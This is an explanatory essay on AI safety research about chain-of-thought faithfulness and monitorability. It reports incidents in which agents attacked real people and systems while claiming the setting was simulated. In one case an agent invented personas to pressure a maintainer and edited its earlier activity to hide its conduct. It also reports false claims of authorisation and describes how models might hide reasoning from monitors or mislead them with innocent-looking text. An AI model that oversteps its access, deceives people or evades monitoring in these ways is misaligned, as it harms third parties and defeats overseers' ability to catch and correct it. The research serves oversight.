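An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was more forthcoming about possible bias. Its target machine had shut down partway through the exercise, and the model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real before concluding that it was a sealed replica. As with Mythos 5, separate copies read the same evidence differently, judging that 66% of it pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When the researchers asked the model whether it had been biased, it always conceded this at least partly. It conceded fully in 60% of its answers, and in 28% it also changed its conclusion and said that the internet was real.

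In the example Anthropic gives, the researcher told the model that it had treated the signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away the other signs, then asked whether that was biased. The model agreed, as a reviewer would hope an honest author would, but the question was leading. The model may have agreed because the description was accurate, or because models tend to agree with the people they talk to.

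The researchers also asked other models about the same transcripts as if those models had done the work. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, admitted bias almost every time, although they had written none of the reasoning. Mythos 5 did so in only about 23% of its answers about its own run. Such an admission can be correct without coming from memory, since any competent reader of the transcript could reach the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that a model may answer differently about another model's actions than about its own.

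The research model's stated intentions were no more reliable than its self-criticism. The researchers asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. The answer was no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those 225, the model continued the task anyway, mostly by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

Claude Opus 4.7 presents a different problem, because it recognised that the company was real. The company had almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and the model took it to be part of the exercise. It said that the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it was authorised to access the system in 75%. When the researchers asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

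The model's first answer about permission is wrong, but it seems to describe the assumption the model acted on. The chain of thought treated the company as part of the exercise, and when the researchers added clear signs that access was forbidden and ran the model again, it mostly left the company alone. The later concession is right about permission but may be a worse guide to what happened, because the model hardly considered permission until it was asked. A reviewer who heard only the concession might conclude that the model had knowingly broken the rules.

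The remaining incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise. In its answers to follow-up questions, it always claimed to be authorised and never said that it was most likely attacking an unrelated third party, although it had raised that possibility in a few places in its chain of thought.

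All these results depend on how the questions are worded, which Anthropic calls the method's most significant weakness. A model often responds differently to "What's going on?" than to a pointed question about whether it is connected to the real internet. An open question may not mention the issue that matters, while a pointed one may suggest it to the model.

### The UK AI Security Institute compares answers with actions

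Mythos 5 was also the main model involved in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access, as was its usual practice at the time. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations across 10 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

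In the worst case, the agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer could still question the author of the change, but this did not help. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity.

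In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Its researchers tried to find out by experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They began by generating a compaction summary for the moment just before the agent submitted its harmful change, so that a model given this summary would resume the work at that point.

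The summary misleadingly called the real people "personas", so any copy that continued from it would have taken the mistake as fact. The researchers first replaced such words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. These included that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that its apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence of wording, and that the attack would affect real people.

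Some copies of the model continued the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the results of their commands, so nothing reached the real internet. Other copies were asked a direct question, such as whether continuing would harm a real person. Because both groups had the same summary, the researchers could compare what the model said about an action with whether it took that action. They ran 225 continuations for each model, 25 at each of nine levels from no clarifications to all 16.

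With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications, counting harmful actions it prepared or attempted as well as those it completed. The researchers then added a section that told the model outright not to attack these people. It still continued in 3 of 25 samples, so a plain prohibition worked much better than facts from which the model had to draw its own conclusion.

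Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The six were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of being in a simulation. The result also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

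The copies that attacked had not been asked the question, so this is not necessarily hypocrisy. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have considered what the question would readily have prompted it to say.

The Institute also tested Mythos 5 in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios. In only 2% of samples, the model mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. When the researchers later asked what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers. Someone who saw only those answers could be misled into thinking the model had often known it was being observed and had behaved accordingly.

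Suppose the reviewer of the payment service asks whether deleting the test could let the system charge customers twice, and the model says that it could and that this would be bad. The reviewer now knows that the deletion was probably a mistake, but not whether the model thought about customers when it deleted the test, or whether it will delete the next such test.

### Counting bad arguments

Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and gave reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared in the models' answers. Many of these sound reasonable until one asks what else would explain the same observation:

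- The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too.
- The project matched the theme of the exercise. But the model had found it by searching for projects that matched the theme.
- A fair exercise must have a solution and would never send anyone after a stranger, so the designers must control this person. This assumes that the attack was the intended solution.
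- Independent sources agreed about the date, which the model took as the mark of a very thorough simulation. Agreement is what one would expect from the real world.

Every model in the comparison produced some invalid justifications, and Mythos 5 produced the most. All the invalid justifications the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable.

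The striking one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because the maintainer was real. Good arguments are easier to find for a truth than for a falsehood, so even an unbiased but careless reasoner would produce most of its bad arguments on the false side. The researchers also drew up the list from answers they had already seen, and one of the tested models, Opus 5, did the classification.

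Two further findings make carelessness a less likely explanation. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, and its answers got worse as the attack went on. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn. Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more and more invalid justifications. Opus 5 assessed the evidence that had come in meanwhile and judged that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the runs and in favour of a link in one. Anthropic had seen the same drift in a different incident, using its own questions.

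### Lying, motivated reasoning or uneven training

A model that says one thing and does another may be lying. The private-note result fits this explanation best, and the July incident leaves little doubt that Mythos 5 can deceive people in pursuit of a task. But a false answer to an investigator is a lie only if the model represents the truth and says something else. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning, and its tools for examining the model's internal states gave only weak hints of hidden doubt. The Institute's results also fit badly with lying. When asked, the model often said that the attack would harm a real person, which a liar who wanted to continue would hide.

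Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning. In people, this means reaching a conclusion partly because they want it to be true, for example by accepting any argument for it and demanding proof of anything against it. People who do this are usually sincere. The researchers suspect that the model's motive was to complete its assigned task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. This would explain why copies that saw the evidence piece by piece, with no task to finish, judged it so differently, and why bad arguments multiplied as the model put more turns into the attack.

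Motivated reasoning alone doesn't explain why the model could say that an attack would harm a real person while a copy with the same summary would go ahead. If it had convinced itself that the person was simulated, it should have said so when asked. Perhaps it convinces itself only when it is about to act and needs to justify the action. A copy that is only answering a question has nothing to justify. In the continued runs, when models did think about harm, they often said that the people or the environment was simulated.

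The Institute's other suggestion is that a model learns from many separate kinds of training exercise, and good behaviour in one kind may not carry over to another. Mythos 5 may have learned to give the right answer when a person asks directly about harm, without learning to apply that answer during a long and difficult task. If so, its later answer is sincere and even correct, but comes from training that had little influence on the work. This resembles the example of adding 36 and 59, in which learning to explain addition was separate from learning to add.

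This seems the best account of the gap between the model's statements and its behaviour, and motivated reasoning seems the best account of the arguments it gives along the way. The evidence about training is thin, though. Järviniemi and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's training data and call their own evidence relatively indirect. Anthropic had access and found no single cause. Transcripts from training contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simple idea that rewards for finishing tasks had taught it. Adding more exercises in good conduct to that stage of training did reduce it on a separate test.

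Both teams studied hacking exercises, where a model often has good reason to suspect that its surroundings are fake, so the rates may be quite different when someone asks a model about a retry limit. Much of their evidence also comes from the models under study. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify a chain of thought or an answer to a question, but say they could not have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought. Anthropic's researchers still trust the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than their other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience is a reason to trust the researchers' interpretations, but it doesn't show that the model's words are accurate.

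## Does a chain of thought state the model's reasons?

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain of thought, unlike a later explanation, can influence the answer. If the agent on the payment service wrote "the bank allows only three attempts" and then changed the limit, that sentence was in its context when it generated the "3". This doesn't prove that the sentence affected the change, and something the model never wrote down may have mattered more.

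Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished between plausible and faithful explanations, a distinction most later work relies on. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need one. Readers' ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility.

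Even a helpful explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its output is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation and so make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, rather than whether they are faithful at all. Every explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find a counterexample.

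A chain of thought can leave out something that determined the answer, such as a colleague's comment in the code saying that three attempts ought to be enough. It can also be idle, meaning that the model would have given the same answer, "3", whatever reasoning it had written first. This is possible because models can carry out several steps of inference in their activations without writing any of them down. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes this ability. Researchers use different tests for the two problems, and a chain of thought may pass one and fail the other.

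### The hint test

To test whether a chain of thought leaves out reasons, a researcher plants an influence and checks whether the model mentions it. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. The researcher then takes the cases in which the model switched to the cued option and measures the share in which the chain of thought mentions the cue.

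Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and the cue always points to a wrong option that the model did not choose the first time. The model switches to the cued option in 300 cases, and its chain of thought mentions the cue in 120 of them, a rate of 120/300, or 40%.

Some of those answers would have moved anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose another 100 answers moved to one of the two options that were neither the original choice nor the cued one. That is 50 per option, so if chance moves spread evenly, about 50 of the 300 moves to the cued option also happened by chance, and the cue caused only about 250. The corrected rate is then between 28% (70/250), if all 50 chance cases mentioned the cue, and 48% (120/250), if none did.

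Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to a 2023 paper by Turpin and others, who found that suggested answers and similar cues in a prompt changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and others applied the method to models trained to reason at length. When a cue had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

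### Tampering with the reasoning

To find idle reasoning, researchers change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If the model already gave its final answer, the remaining sentences had made no difference to it.
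- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue, in case the exact phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss.
- They replaced the whole text with dots, in case the model benefited only from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Here the written reasoning clearly affected the answer.

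On other tasks, the answer often didn't depend on the reasoning. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for the algebra problems. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, and replacing it with dots brought no gain in accuracy over answering without reasoning. On most of the tasks, larger models relied less on what they had written. Lanham and colleagues caution that the reasoning may accurately describe how the model reached its answer even if the model didn't need it, and may leave something out even if the model did.

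Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test with planted mistakes on more recent models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Across 21,238 such continuations from Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it depended most on its written reasoning on the tasks it found hardest.

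Jia and Mu treat any recovery from the planted error as a sign that the text did not determine the answer. That inference seems hasty when the model writes something like "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", because it may have caught the error by reading the text. It is hard to tell how often this happened, because Jia and Mu had another model sort the recoveries into silent and explicit ones, and the silent share ranged from 4% to 89% depending on that model's instructions. The figures for errors that carried through did not depend on those instructions.

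Both kinds of test involve an artificial prompt or artificial reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used neither in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, asking separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no, reasoning correctly about the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, which is wrong. In the example they print, its reasoning for the wrong answer was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

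Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and its errors followed a general tendency to answer yes or no on similar questions. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. They suspect that the models leaned towards an answer first and then found arguments for it, but acknowledge that the changed wording may instead have led the model to recall different facts, which then determined the answer.

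### Twelve models and six cues

Most of the early hint tests covered only a few models. Young tested 12 reasoning models with published weights, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 498 questions and six kinds of cue. This took 41,832 runs. Five of the cues consisted of added text, and they moved the answer to the cued option in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought had acknowledged the cue as a reason for the answer:

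| Cue | What the model read with the question | Answers moved | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model had chosen this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag marked as the answer key gives this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
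| Leaked key | Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth cue reordered the options so that the wrong answer always came first, and it changed few answers. Models acknowledged social pressure least and cues that involved breaking rules most, although Young had expected them to acknowledge the subtle cues least.

Across all the text cues, the acknowledgment rate averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate. The type of cue could matter more than the choice of model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader cue in 96.4% of cases and the professor's opinion in 24.2%. The average therefore depends on which cues moved the most answers, and giving the five cues equal weight would lower it to about 63%.

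Young also counted every answer that changed to the cued option, without subtracting changes that would have happened by chance. The software always picked the most likely token, which removes most random variation, but any added sentence can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Some of the changes counted as unacknowledged influence may therefore not have been caused by the cue's content.

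### What reaches the final answer

These rates describe the thinking text, which many reviewers never see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared it with the final answer that the same models gave the user. Among 10,506 cases in which the model gave the cued wrong answer, words related to the cue appeared as follows:

| Where the cue-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
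| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Thinking text and final answer | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case, with such words in its thinking text 93% of the time and in none of its 819 final answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared in the thinking text alone in only 19.6% of cases. Models mentioned the professor's opinion in both places more often than any other cue, but they tended not to mention an earlier answer or a leaked key in the final answer.

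The comparison rests on searches for single words, some of them very common. "Consistent" counted as acknowledging the earlier-answer cue, and "evaluation" as acknowledging the grader cue. A thinking text thousands of tokens long can contain such a word by accident much more easily than a short answer can. This probably inflates the gap, though it would hardly explain a model that never mentioned any of the cues in 819 answers. Young describes the pattern in *Lie to Me* as models suppressing what they recognise. A simpler reading is that models have learned to keep final answers brief and free of working notes. Either way, a reviewer who gets only the agent's closing message about the retry limit lacks the text where an influence is most likely to appear.

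### Cues that models admit only when asked

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran the hint test with 11 widely used models. Under ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7%. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Claude Opus 4 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models were told that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, the overall rate was 21.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. When asked afterward whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes in 99.4% of the trials with ordinary instructions.

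The evidence doesn't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the cues and deliberately left them out. The cue was still in the context when the follow-up question arrived, so a model could find it then even if it had played no part before. The question was also leading, as Mehta acknowledges. In a separate experiment, Mehta told models in advance to look for hints and report them, and they reported hints in 150 of 220 trials that contained none. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of trials in which the models followed the misleading cue from 29.5% to 53.2%.

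The 20.7% figure overstates the problem, because Mehta counted every trial with a cue, including those in which the model ignored it. In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, with a tag marking a wrong option as verified. It answered correctly and didn't mention the tag, which hadn't influenced its answer.

Hidden influence did occur. In the main experiment, models gave the cued answer without mentioning the cue 382 times, and Mehta records a denial in the follow-up for 317 of these. Models failed to confirm seeing the cue only about 33 times, so in most of the 317 cases they presumably confirmed seeing it but denied that it had influenced them. If so, the follow-up question got accurate answers about the cue's presence, which a reader could check in the prompt, but not about its influence, which only the model might have been able to report.

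### Why the rates disagree

Researchers have tested DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly, and the published figures for how often it acknowledges a cue range from about a third to almost always:

| Study | Cases counted | What counted as an acknowledgement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | All trials with a cue | Words and phrases from a list | 32.3% |
| Chen and others | Cases where the cue influenced the answer | A Claude Sonnet model's verdict | 39% |
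| Young | Answers that moved to the cued option | Claude Sonnet 4's verdict | 74.8% |
| Young | The same answers | Any of 38 search patterns | 91.6% |
| Young | The same answers | The search patterns, then a vote of three models | 94.8% |

Young's cues were also more explicit than those of Chen and others, and the version of DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between the two studies. These differences make it impossible to say whether the studies contradict each other or whether models have become more open over time.

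The last three rows come from Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), which applied all three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, so only the classifier can explain the spread. The overall rates were 74.4% for the search patterns, 82.6% for the patterns followed by a vote, and 69.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of twelve with the patterns and vote, and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

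Young thinks the classifiers measure different things. A search finds any mention of the cue, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on it. A model might write that the professor favours C, say it will work the problem out independently, and arrive at C. It has then mentioned the cue but denied that it mattered. For the professor cue, there were 883 cases that only the patterns and vote counted as acknowledged, and 2 that only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The stricter standard is closer to what a reviewer wants to know. But Young had no human labels to check the verdicts against, and the objection that Jacovi and Goldberg raised against human readers can also be raised against a model that judges dependence by reading.

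For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) leaves the hint test out of its comparison of explanations. Other measures also have problems. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models on questions with hints and found that some automatic measures ranked them as expected, while one reversed the order. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) cites work by Gur-Arieh and others in which the experimenters fixed in advance which texts were unfaithful, and tests that tamper with the reasoning did worse than chance at identifying them.

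In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a more basic objection to the hint test, that it confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. They took chains of thought that failed to mention an influential cue and applied other tests, such as replacing the reasoning with dots. For some models, more than half passed, because the answer depended on the written reasoning. They also drew many new samples for each question. Over 16 attempts, Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, though extra attempts barely helped with cues hidden in tags or formatting.

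A chain of thought that omits a cue can still be useful for some purposes, because the omission doesn't mean that the rest of the text is false or played no part in the model's answer. But it is little help to a reviewer who needs to know about that particular cue. If the agent's chain of thought left out the colleague's comment, the record of that run is still incomplete, even though fifteen other samples might have included it.

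### Steps that look important

A reviewer who reads a long chain of thought will naturally look for the turning point, perhaps a line that begins "wait". Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, checked whether readers can find the steps that mattered. They ran the model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If V is the share before the step and Q the share after it, the step's importance is

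A = Q − V.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Only the second sentence changed the chance that the model would reach its original answer, though the two look equally important. It led the model to find a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 0.1. Such steps were rare, making up 1.8% of all steps in the mathematics solutions of Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. Other models asked to identify these steps from the text did better than guessing, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but on correct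 solutions they reached only 10% to 20% of the best possible score.

A solution can require a step that isn't consequential in this sense. If a capable model would have worked out an intermediate result sooner or later, writing it down doesn't change the odds. The method also detects jumps, so it could miss a bias that builds up a little with each sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists this gradual bias as one way a hint might work.

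Du and colleagues then combined their measure with a hint test. Qwen3-1.7B, now with thinking on, judged 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had blamed the writer. When a cue suggested that the writer was not to blame, the model agreed 95% of the time. It gave the same verdict in 37% of cases without the cue, so the hint test has to keep only the answers that changed. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it.

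In most of the cued responses, then, no single step made much difference, including any step that mentioned the cue. Such a chain of thought could pass the hint test and still have no effect on the answer. It could also be accurate, since a model may correctly name an influence that settled its answer before it began writing. Other evidence suggests that cues can take effect this early. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on models' activations from before any reasoning. The classifiers predicted whether a model would use a planted hint as accurately as another model that read the full chain of thought.

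### From exam questions to a working session

Exam questions are short, the cues are artificial, and a model can often answer without writing anything, but an agent that spends hours on a payment service has to keep its intermediate results somewhere. Pan and colleagues report that a model's number of layers limits how many steps it can take in its activations, and no model could debug a program in its activations alone. The results on difficulty from Lanham and colleagues and from Jia and Mu also suggest that models rely more on their written reasoning as the work gets harder.

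But a long session contains many small decisions, and some are easier than an exam question. The agent needs written reasoning to find out why a test keeps timing out, but not to type "3" instead of "4" or to delete a file. The reasoning may therefore determine the general course of the work but have little effect on the one line the reviewer asks about.

Working sessions also seem to contain plenty of natural cues. A manager's remark in the issue tracker that three attempts should be enough resembles the professor's opinion. A compaction summary stating that the agent had already settled on three resembles the earlier-answer cue, which the models Young tested acknowledged least. Nobody has shown that models acknowledge these natural cues at rates similar to those in the experiments.

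There is still little direct evidence from agents. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of models and agent software on tasks whose consequences looked real. When the researchers withheld the decisive evidence, agents sometimes acted anyway, and they reacted more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to the missing evidence alone. The study covers the evidence available to the agents but does not show what they internally relied on. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a social simulation generally carried out their stated decisions, but those decisions often did not follow from the preceding reasoning. The measured gap between stated and actual decisions also varied tenfold with the method used to extract the stated decision from the text.

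None of the percentages can be applied to the retry limit, because the models were mostly small or are no longer current, and a reviewer can't know which cues in a session, if any, influenced the agent's choice of limit. Several of the findings are still relevant to reading the agent's chain of thought. The failing test may have caused the choice even if the chain of thought never mentions it. A sentence about the bank's cap may have changed the agent's choice or had no effect on a choice already made, and a reviewer can't tell which from the wording. Finding that three is the right limit doesn't help much either, because *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found only a weak association between a correct answer and a faithful chain of thought.

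## Is an incomplete chain of thought still useful to a reviewer?

A reviewer rarely needs to know everything that influenced a choice. In the payment service, the reviewer mainly wants to know whether the agent deleted the test to make a failure go away. A line such as "this still times out, I'll remove it" is strong evidence that it did, even if the agent never wrote down the manager's remark that led it to pick three. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) takes much the same view. It argues that consistent faithfulness is a very high bar, and that most safety analyses might not require it. It proposes thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning than as a narrative of its reasoning.

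### Tasks too long to do without writing

An incomplete chain of thought is still likely to contain useful information, because the model sometimes can't do a task without it. When a task needs more steps than the model can take in its activations, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Those results must then be in the text, even if other reasoning is missing.

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this argument by asking models to fool a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's text and looks for something specific. In one of their experiments, described by METR (2025), a model had to solve a difficult problem in biology, chemistry or physics while making its reasoning appear to be about a different subject. The monitor then judged how likely it was that the text contained reasoning about a second subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini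 2.5 Pro both failed to fool the monitor without help, because they had to work through the problem in the text it was reading.

METR's study adapted the hint test. The researchers gave models clues to questions that the models could not feasibly answer unaided, then checked whether an automated monitor could tell from the chain of thought that a model had used a clue. Some clues were simple, while others required written reasoning to use. When a clue required written reasoning, the chain of thought almost always contained enough for the monitor to detect its use, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*.

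This helps to explain the poor results of the ordinary hint tests. A model can adopt a professor's opinion without working anything out, so it can follow the opinion and write about something else. A clue that takes ten steps to decode leaves traces of those steps in the chain of thought. The argument therefore applies when a model writes a complicated schedule of waits between payment attempts, but not when it deletes a test.

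A model could also, in principle, hide the necessary steps in text about something else. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for this ability and reported the results in the model's safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra could solve an extra mathematics problem while working on another task, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected this. OpenAI concluded that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning.

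*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), a LessWrong essay that quotes the system card at length, disputes this conclusion. It argues that someone plotting a revolution can still use a notebook that the secret police will read, by writing down train schedules and leaving out the revolution. Similarly, a harmful plan may need a great deal of written reasoning, none of which looks harmful. The objection seems right, because the necessity argument shows only that the hard steps will leave a written trace, and those steps may not reveal what the plan was for.

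### Monitorability and how researchers measure it

The question for a reviewer is how well a reader can detect a particular thing from the available evidence. AI safety researchers call this monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it, roughly, as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to work out what it is doing and whether it is working as it should.

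Unlike faithfulness, monitorability depends on who is reading, what else they can see, and what they are looking for. A chain of thought can have either property without the other. The agent's line about the timeout makes the deleted test easy to catch, even though the text leaves out the manager's remark. A model may also accurately write down the false assumption it is acting on, and the monitor may believe it.

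Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed three kinds of test. Each needs cases in which the experimenters already know the right answer:

- In an intervention test, the experimenters make a controlled change to the input, such as adding the manager's remark to half of the sessions. The monitor has to detect the resulting change in the model's behaviour from its reasoning.
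- In a process test, the problem has known routes to a solution, and the monitor has to judge whether the model took a valid one.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict some property of the finished work, such as whether the code cheats its tests.

They score a monitor by multiplying two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good cases that it lets through:

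g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a company assembles 100 sessions in which the agent deleted a failing test to hide the failure, and 100 in which the deleted test was obsolete. A monitor flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its score is the fraction of the first group it flags times the fraction of the second it doesn't flag, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a monitor can't score well by flagging sessions indiscriminately.

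A monitor with a respectable score can still raise many false alarms, because bad cases are usually rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions contain such a deletion. The monitor flags 16 of these, along with 98 of the 980 harmless sessions, so only 14% of its flags are correct. It could still be useful, because the reviewer looks at 114 sessions instead of 1,000 and misses four of the 20 bad deletions.

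OpenAI's tests of Astra used three monitors. One saw the inputs and the chain of thought, another saw the inputs and the actions, and the third saw everything. Comparing them gives some idea of what the reasoning adds. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which presents the work of Guan and colleagues, reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The deleted test shows why it might be, since the action is the same whether the test was obsolete or inconvenient, and only the reasoning is likely to show which it was.

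All such scores also depend on the monitor. Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, and a weaker monitor would presumably have found less in the same text.

### Monitors that believe what they read

A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. When Mythos 5 got into a real company's database, it kept writing, wrongly, that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic found that its offline monitors, models that read transcripts after a session, would have missed the incident because they accepted this reasoning.

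Besides Anthropic's case, another sign of trouble comes from research that Brodsky (2026) covered for *Science News* in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*. The research suggests that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Tests of monitorability mostly score a monitor on whether it notices admissions. In many of the cases people worry about, there is no admission, because the model has described what it is doing in terms that make it sound acceptable. If the payment agent writes "this test covers behaviour we no longer support", a monitor looking for signs of cheating will find a plausible reason to delete the test. A human reviewer who reads that line before looking at the test may be convinced just as easily.

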